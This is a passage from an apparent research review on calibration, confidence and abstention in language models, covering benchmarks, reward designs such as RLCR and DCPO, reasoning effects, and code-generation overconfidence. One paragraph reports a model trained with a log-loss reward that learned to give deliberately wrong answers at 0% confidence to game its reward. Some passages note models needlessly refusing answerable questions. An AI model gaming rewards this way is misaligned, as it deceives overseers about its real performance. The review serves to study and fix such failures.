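|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 30 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0.730 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 16 | 43 | 5 | 2 | 0.813 | 3 |
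| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 18 | 41 | 6 | 3 | 0.779 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 27 | 38 | 2 | 7 | 0.668 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 31 | 12 | 46 | 11 | 10 | 0.823 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 17 | 44 | 12 | 20 | 0.751 | 10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol drops from first to fourteenth because it answers so many questions it should refuse. On the tremor question, which gives no diagnosis, Sol recommended propranolol, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer. But Gemini was too cautious on another question, declining to say when evidence is hearsay even though the term has a standard legal definition.

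Unequal costs explain less of this reordering than the benchmark's purpose suggests. Sol falls to nineteenth even when costs are ignored and every proper refusal counts as a right answer, so most of its drop comes from including unanswerable questions. The effect of costs is clearer in a comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave fewer wrong answers than Sol and needlessly refused only slightly more questions, yet has a lower UtilityAUC. Its errors must have been on questions with higher costs.

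The payoffs also restore some of the incentive to guess. Because the penalty for a needless refusal is 2, an answerable question is worth attempting when the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. At the median L of 2 this threshold is zero, so any guess beats refusing, and at an L of 15 it is 81%. When Lei and colleagues varied the refusal penalty, the ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4, but from about 16 upwards it changed a lot, in favour of models like Sol that seldom refuse.

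More reasoning did not reliably help. Switching it on raised accuracy on answerable questions for all four models tested, but all four also refused fewer of the unanswerable ones. MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but its proper refusals of unanswerable ones fell from 82% to 58%, and its UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691. The plain instruction to answer only if confident helped much more, raising UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13 over asking the question alone. When Lei and colleagues instead asked the models to weigh the consequences of an error before deciding, DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better than with the plain instruction and the other three did worse.

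### Do models act on their confidence?

The models' stated confidence contained information that their decisions about whether to answer did not reflect. When Lei and colleagues ranked responses by stated confidence instead of by whether the model had answered, UtilityAUC rose for all five models they tested. The gain was about 0.06 without the instruction to answer only if confident, and 0.03 to 0.04 with it.

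Wang and colleagues tested whether models use this information. They gave ten models questions from GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam and a graduate-level science test, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

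At a penalty of 10, the answer threshold is 91%, so a model that answers with 51% stated confidence has a regret of 4.4 points by its own estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the scores if a simple program, instead of the model, had decided whether to answer by comparing the stated confidence with the threshold. These results are for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, scaled for the size of the penalty. Always abstaining would score zero.

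| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score if the model decides | Score if the program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Averaged over all ten models, the program would have raised the score from −0.73 to −0.19. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from the models ignoring their stated confidence, and the rest from that confidence being too high. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

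Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report evidence that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured confidence from the token probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

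To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it was confident, did the same for 25 where it was not, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions without interference, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

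This is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it doesn't establish that this something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. Adding that difference may partly have strengthened or weakened a tendency to abstain, regardless of the model's confidence in its answer. Using only questions that the model had answered correctly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

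In a last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma mostly failed to follow the instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They had also left out a Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of questions when first given the option.

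The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because both are true of a model with a fixed confidence cut-off that ignores the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues mainly show that a model which abstains at all tends to do so when its confidence is low. Wang and colleagues show that the amount of abstention doesn't follow the penalty for an error. The set-up used by Kumaran and colleagues also favoured abstention in other ways. Their models could choose it as a numbered option, and the prompt warned, falsely, that some questions might have no right answer. Their last experiment stated the threshold as a percentage, whereas a penalty of 10 has to be converted into a threshold of 91%. They also chose a model and a prompt that produced abstention, so their results show what models can do more than what they usually do.

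The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference, since both groups tested versions of DeepSeek-V3. UtilityBench is consistent with this reading, because directly telling models to hold back worked there, while telling them to weigh consequences mostly didn't. The format of the decision also matters. Models offered paid coding contracts, described later, made choices that were close to rational given their own estimates.

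GPT-4o's abstentions weren't always worthwhile either. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With the option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Abstaining therefore removed about 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 questions, which improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

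### Training the model or filtering its answers

If a model doesn't adjust its cut-off to the penalty for a wrong answer, a developer can train it to do so or let a separate program decide whether to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) compares the two approaches with Qwen3-14B, an open model. Each question came with a threshold t and the scoring described earlier: 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for abstaining.

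The training approach used reinforcement learning on 504 questions, with this score as the reward and thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. In the filtering approach, the original model answered every question, and a second step released each answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above t. The simplest filter used the model's P(True) for its own answer, recalibrated on 500 questions. Another filter, a learned selector, was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right.

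The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, which had not appeared in training, on two sets of factual questions:

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Best-scoring reinforcement-learning variant | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
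| Recalibrated P(True) filter | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the original, but not much more responsive to the threshold. When the threshold t rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered fell by only two percentage points, about the same as in a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold. With the learned selector, the share fell from about 41% to 21%.

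The training method may explain part of this. It samples several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If all of them are answers, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

(c − t) − (average c of the others − t) = c − average c of the others

The model learns about the threshold from a question only when its responses to that question include both answers and abstentions. Otherwise, the threshold cancels out. Results varied so much between training runs that none of the differences between reinforcement-learning variants was reliable. A longer run or a different method might do better.

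The selector also took less time to train, with three runs totaling 1.9 hours on a single machine, against 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. It outperformed the simple filter because it was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85, whereas refitting the original P(True) scores with the same 8,000 labels changed nothing.

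Other filters use the model's internal activations. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on them to predict whether an output is right. It measures the payoff from accepting or rejecting outputs, averaged over all thresholds, on a scale where a perfect filter scores 1. Across six models, the average score on MMLU exam questions was 0.72 with the model's raw confidence, up to 0.79 after recalibration and up to 0.83 with activations. For requests to use software tools, the figures were 0.53, 0.78 and 0.88. On both tasks, simple recalibration achieved more than half of the improvement that activations did.

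A filter's performance still depends on the questions used to fit it. The learned selector was fitted only on TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers it released on NQ-Open were marked wrong. To score above zero, its error rate had to be below 35% at one threshold and 15% at the other. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but failed the exact-match grading. A human reviewer found 40 such mistakes in a sample of 150 responses from both question sets. Correcting them raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, still slightly below what a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored.

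## Mathematics: what reasoning and reward training do to confidence

Most mathematics problems have a single right answer that a program can check, so developers rely on them to train models to reason at length. Whether that reasoning also improves a model's calibration depends on which confidence signal is measured. Michael and colleagues found reasoning models far better calibrated than chat models at predicting ages at death. But the two groups also differed in size, developer and training data, so reasoning may not have been the cause.

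Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by comparing models with themselves. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the model. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on 1,171 problems and sampled eight replies to each problem. The problems were 673 open-answer mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the AMC and AIME competitions, and 498 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). With reasoning on, the models wrote about 4.5 times as much text, and the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt at MATH-500 rose from 84% to 95%.

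### When wrong answers coincide

Sample agreement works as a confidence signal because a model that doesn't know the answer tends to give different answers each time. Suppose three of eight replies are right. If the other five are all different, the right answer is still the most common one, and its 38% agreement gives the user reason to be careful. If the other five all give the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common, with 63% agreement. If all eight replies give the same wrong answer, agreement is 100%, the same as if all eight were right.

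Althoubi measures how often wrong answers coincide with a collision index. For a problem with n wrong replies, of which nₐ give the particular wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers

This is the chance that two wrong replies, picked at random, give the same answer. If three of five wrong replies say 12 and the others say 15 and 20, the index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. The table gives the average over problems with at least two wrong replies:

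| Question set | Answers | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AMC | Open | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| AIME | Open | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 options | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. (Random guessing among the wrong options would give 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, so errors coincide far more than chance would allow in either mode.)

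A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, and the remaining errors may be on harder problems, where wrong answers might coincide more anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes produced at least two wrong replies. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12. Some of these comparisons use only 12 to 30 problems, and fewer than half are statistically clear on their own, so the case for the effect is that all nine differences are in the same direction.

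With reasoning on, agreement was also slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC for the smaller model fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets pooled, and the larger model showed similar drops. Pooling probably exaggerates the difference. Without reasoning, the smaller model got most of its replies wrong on 80% of the AIME problems, and those replies varied widely, so AIME problems were easy to distinguish from simpler ones by their low agreement. When each set was scored separately, agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five.

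The practical damage is small, because reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong. On average, it reduced the share of problems with fewer than half the replies correct from 37% to 14%. Across the study's eight models, including Olmo and Gemma models, taking the most common of eight answers on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of the errors of a single attempt, both with and without reasoning.

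Weighting the votes by confidence did not fix the remaining errors. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote nearly always gave the same answer as the plain vote.

### Token probability after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning weakens token probability as a confidence measure more than it weakens agreement. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on four question sets that included visual mathematics. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches and the model answered 3. The probability of that answer rose sharply as the model's written reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

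The model assigns its answer a high probability because its reasoning has already determined that answer, as Yaldiz and colleagues found in text classification. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so the length of the reasoning isn't the cause.

Welch and colleagues measured how much a user gains by rejecting the least confident answers first, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. In their main comparison, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, token probability was often the best signal when the model answered directly. Token probability became substantially less reliable when a prompt asked for reasoning, even where accuracy improved, and the decline was larger in a version trained to reason. Agreement among ten samples stayed reliable and often improved.

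The two studies therefore differ on whether reasoning makes agreement slightly better or slightly worse. They used different tasks and measures, and a small difference could go either way. In both studies, agreement holds up much better than the probability of the answer's tokens. When Althoubi fitted a predictor of correctness to six signals at once, the smaller Qwen3 model's token probability got a positive weight without reasoning and a negative one with it, meaning that a higher probability counted against the answer. But the larger model's weight was negative in both modes. These weights apply only after allowing for the other five signals, so a negative weight doesn't establish that high token probability predicts errors on its own.

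Words of doubt in the reasoning are also a poor guide to errors. Counting phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" seemed to predict the smaller model's errors on MATH-500 well, with an AUROC of 0.81. Once Althoubi removed the effect of answer length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Hard problems produce longer answers, which contain more of these words.

### Stated confidence with more or less reasoning

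Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested whether more reasoning makes a model overconfident. They wrote 47 trick questions on subjects such as counting, logic and spatial puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question under four different instructions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The instructions ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work.

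They conclude that calibration is worst after brief reasoning, because a short chain can commit the model to a wrong answer but is too short to correct it. They base this on expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little, 0.050 with a moderate amount and 0.015 with the most. If these figures cover the same answers as the published overconfidence gaps, they cannot be right, because ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.245 with the most reasoning.

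However, reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. Without reasoning, the model averaged about 95% confidence and got 46% right. With the most reasoning, it averaged 98% and got 74% right. Accuracy rose a lot, while confidence hardly moved because it was already near the top of the scale.

Even that evidence is weak, because only 42% of the replies contained a usable answer and confidence rating. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that an unsure model may be less likely to give a usable number. They also tested a larger Llama model, but only without reasoning, and its gap was 15.5 points.

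Long reasoning doesn't remove overconfidence when every step has to be right. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models, including reasoning models such as o3, on proofs that a program can check line by line. For one task, filling gaps in a chain of equations, they also compared the models' stated confidence with their results. Miscalibration was widespread and mostly overconfidence, so a cut-off on stated confidence did not reliably select correct proofs. The models also often wrote proofs with faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps separately. Checking each step separately might therefore catch errors that a single confidence rating misses.

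### What a reward for correctness teaches

Most reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues criticise the same scoring in tests because it rewards guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model gives it with 99% confidence or 10%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3-8B through this kind of training and tested it on AIME problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

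The reward allows a model to become extremely confident but does not require it. Some researchers argue that extreme confidence is inevitable, because a model maximises the reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. But a model that spreads its probability over many correct responses earns just as much. Since the reward does not discourage extreme confidence either, nothing in it stops a model from drifting that way.

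### Adding the squared error to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence p. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

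Reward = c − (p − c)²

An answer given at full confidence scores 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given at zero confidence scores 0.

The obvious fear is that a model could learn to give answers it knows are wrong, state 0% confidence and collect a perfect calibration score. The algebra rules this out. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as shown earlier for the Brier score, so

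Expected reward = q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when the model's stated probability p equals q, the answer's true chance of being right. The best expected reward is therefore q², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Even an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.04 at best, more than the zero for an answer that is certainly wrong.

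Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but using it in place of the squared error breaks this guarantee. The best expected reward becomes

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

| Chance of being right | Best expected reward, squared error | Best expected reward, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

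With log loss, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, which is more than the expected reward for an honest attempt at a hard problem.

Damani and colleagues show that a surely wrong answer can have a higher expected reward than one that might be right, unless the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the most by which the scoring rule can penalise a right answer more than a wrong one at the same confidence. For squared error that amount is exactly 1, so RLCR's reward of 1 only just meets the requirement. If the squared-error term were doubled, the best expected reward for an answer with probability q of being right would be 2q² − q, which is negative when q is below 50%. For log loss the amount is unlimited, so no finite reward is enough, though a larger one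 reduces the problem. With a reward of 5 instead of 1, a surely wrong answer would have the higher expected reward only when the other answer's chance of being right was below about 2%.

Damani and colleagues produced the failure in a small experiment. A model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. When trained with log loss, the model answered −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. Training with the squared error instead gave 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the log-loss version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than RLCR, so the danger depends on how many questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly.

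### Results on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection, one with the correctness reward and the other with RLCR. The first three sets in the table test mathematics, and the rest test knowledge and reasoning that the training did not cover.

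| Test set | Correctness reward: accuracy | ECE | RLCR: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 68.8% | 0.30 | 68.7% | 0.05 |
| MATH-500 | 59.2% | 0.43 | 59.8% | 0.12 |
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 0.05 | 89.6% | 0.12 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3% | 0.43 | 61.0% | 0.10 |
| GPQA | 50.0% | 0.53 | 43.3% | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 49.7% | 0.55 | 48.3% | 0.18 |
| CommonsenseQA | 89.3% | 0.13 | 90.1% | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA | 15.2% | 0.84 | 12.0% | 0.54 |

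On the three mathematics sets, RLCR lowered average ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.17, while accuracy hardly changed. Half the Brier score is the average loss over all answer thresholds, so a user who acted on the stated confidence would lose an average of about 0.085 per question instead of 0.14.

On mathematics, ordinary reward training for correctness lowered ECE from 0.39 to 0.26, because the model was close to certain both before and after training but got more answers right. On unfamiliar tasks, the same reward raised average ECE from 0.45 to 0.49. Puri's remark in MIT EECS's article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that "the models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time" therefore fits the unfamiliar tasks but not mathematics.

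RLCR helped on average on unfamiliar tasks, but the model was still poorly calibrated on two of them, in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA it got 90% right, which leaves room for at most 10 points of overconfidence, so most of its calibration error of 0.34 must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, it got only 12% right and was badly overconfident. If the errors in each set ran in one direction, the model's confidence averaged about 56% on CommonsenseQA and 66% on SimpleQA, so a user comparing those averages would have trusted the less accurate answers more.

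Training on a different kind of question generalized somewhat better. Damani and colleagues also trained the model on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward. On six unfamiliar datasets, ECE averaged 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both trained models answered incorrectly, but the model trained only for correctness gave 100% confidence and the RLCR model gave 25%.

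Most of this gain comes from the reward. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and the model used less than half as many tokens. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate training run that gave half a point for abstaining produced an ECE of 0.31, which is little better, since rewarding abstention teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold.

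A second model can estimate confidence in the first model's answers, though this requires training and running two models. Damani and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the correctness-trained model's answers. On mathematics, this judge matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, a version of the judge trained on the squared error came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.27 against 0.25.

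RLCR matched the judge on mathematics after a short warm-up on 500 examples in which a stronger model had written the analysis of possible errors. AUROC rose to 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08. But accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space, a habit from its mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

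Damani and colleagues also found that weighting votes by RLCR's confidence beat a plain majority vote, contrary to Althoubi's finding. Althoubi tested signals from models without this kind of calibration training, which may explain the difference. It would be worth running Althoubi's stricter statistical test on RLCR models before generating the extra samples that voting requires.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

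Ma and colleagues argue that a reward combining accuracy and calibration has a built-in conflict. Training can lower an overconfident model's confidence on a problem either by making it write a lower number after the same answer or by making it produce different responses that usually come with lower confidence. If confidence is at all informative about correctness, those different responses are wrong more often, so producing them lowers accuracy. Their proof shows that the changes that improve accuracy then conflict with those that improve calibration, in proportion to the covariance between confidence and correctness.

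This doesn't contradict the derivation of q², which shows where the combined reward is highest. Ma and colleagues describe the steps a model takes to get there. Training can push the model in conflicting directions along the way, even if the maximum itself involves no trade-off.

Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), blocks the second route. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. A reward for correctness adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and a reward for calibration adjusts only the confidence.

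DCPO also uses a steadier target for confidence. Whether a single reply is right is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem. This kind of training already draws a group of replies to each problem, and the share that are right (75% if six of eight are) is a much better estimate. Used alone, that share would teach the model to give right and wrong replies to a problem the same confidence, so DCPO combines it with whether the particular reply was right.

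On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. It raised accuracy by 11.8%, as much as the correctness reward did and 4.3% more than RLCR.

Other results make it less clear that the separation itself helps. In a similar experiment on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy was the same as with RLCR, but ECE was worse, at 0.08 instead of 0.03. They suspect that the finished model was a poor starting point; DCPO instead trains both parts at once. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses confidence to improve the answers too. With its method, CREDO, the model learns more from replies where confidence and outcome disagree, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. This improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics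 and code.

All these rewards may also be limited by the narrow range of confidence that models state, a problem Yaldiz and colleagues also met. Reinforcement learning can't reward low confidence in a wrong answer if the model never states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that confidence stayed bunched on a few high values during RLCR training, and that the model rarely gave low confidence for wrong answers. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a wider range of values gave lower Brier scores and better discrimination without reducing accuracy. This fits the benefit Damani and colleagues got from their warm-up.

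### What trained confidence tracks

A model trained to state accurate confidence might learn to recognise its errors, or it might learn something easier that usually gives the same result. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested which of these happens in ten small open models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered arithmetic, medicine and a range of academic subjects, and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

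They compared the predictions with two quantities. One was the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gave to the right option. The other was its consistency, which measures how concentrated its answers are, right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and ln M when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

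Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, though part of the increase may come from measuring confidence differently, by reading it from the models' internal activations instead of asking for a number.

What the models had learned depended on the subject. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations on test questions were:

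| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialities. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

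On medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, its trained confidence was therefore much too high. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Yax and colleagues explain that a model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth, and can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. It has information about how concentrated its answers are on any question, but it has to learn from marked examples how often it is right on a particular subject.

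Yax and colleagues trained these models by direct supervision, and the models answered without reasoning, so reward-trained reasoning models may behave differently. If reasoning models also learn to base confidence on consistency, that confidence would be less reliable, because Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, and confidence would be high on those errors. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that calibration training in vision-language models lowered ECE without making stated confidence depend more on the reasoning that led to the answer. A developer who wants to rely on trained confidence in a new subject therefore needs marked examples from that subject, both to train on and to check the result.

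## Code generation: confidence checked by running tests

Code, like mathematics, has answers that a program can check. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they accept any solution that works, even if it has little text in common with another correct solution. An early benchmark study, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 on filling in missing lines in open-source Python projects. About half of the lines that passed the projects' tests differed from the original, so a simple text comparison would have marked them wrong.

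The study, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering, found that token probability did not reliably predict whether code was correct. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests.

Measuring a model's confidence in a program is difficult partly because many token probabilities must be combined into one number. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a 95% probability, their average is 95% and their product is 0.6%. The average measures how predictable a typical token is, and the product measures how likely the model was to write exactly that text, but neither is the chance that the program works. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of one set of short problems, but the products of its token probabilities were close to zero.

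### Wrong programs that pass

Tests check only the cases their writers thought of. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of a bug-fixing benchmark and found that 19.78% of the fixes previously counted as successful were wrong. Weak tests therefore hide overconfidence. A model that states 80% confidence and passes the tests on 80% of tasks looks calibrated, but if a fifth of the passing programs are wrong, its accuracy is 64% and it is 16 points overconfident.

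Working code often has security flaws. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best result for code that was both working and secure, from Claude Fable 5, was only 25.1%. For every agent, about two thirds or more of the working programs were insecure. For example, a program might import ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. An agent could therefore be perfectly calibrated about whether its code works and still be badly overconfident about whether it is safe to use.

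### Overconfident failures in four code models

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define an overconfident failure as a program that fails its tests despite a high confidence score. Because scores run higher in some models than in others, they set no fixed cut-off for "high" and so give no single figure for how common these failures are. Instead, they compare the scores of failing and passing programs. For a task that required comparing every pair of items in a list, CodeLlama wrote one program that did so and another that compared only neighbouring items, and gave both a similar average token probability.

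The experiments used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of Python problems. HumanEval+ has 164 short functions to write, MBPP+ has 378 introductory problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use 139 software libraries. The table gives average token probability for MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Model | MBPP+: pass rate | Passing programs | Failing programs | BigCodeBench: pass rate | Passing programs | Failing programs |
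|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.925 | 0.919 | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.944 | 0.938 | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.924 | 0.922 | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 0.901 | 0.881 | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 |

Failing programs had almost the same token probability as passing ones, and for two models on BigCodeBench their probability was higher. Looking only at the least probable tenth of each program's tokens hardly helped to tell failing programs from passing ones, and on BigCodeBench it increased the failing programs' lead in probability.

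Faulty logic may not fully explain that reversal. Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder did about equally well on the two easier sets, but on BigCodeBench Qwen2.5-Coder passed less than half as often. Some of its failures may be repetitive or badly formatted output, which a model can generate with high token probability.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried 17 confidence signals on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, including disagreement among samples and ratings by another model. The best signal for each model and problem set had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70, and no single signal was best in every case. Signals measured before the model wrote any code did no better.

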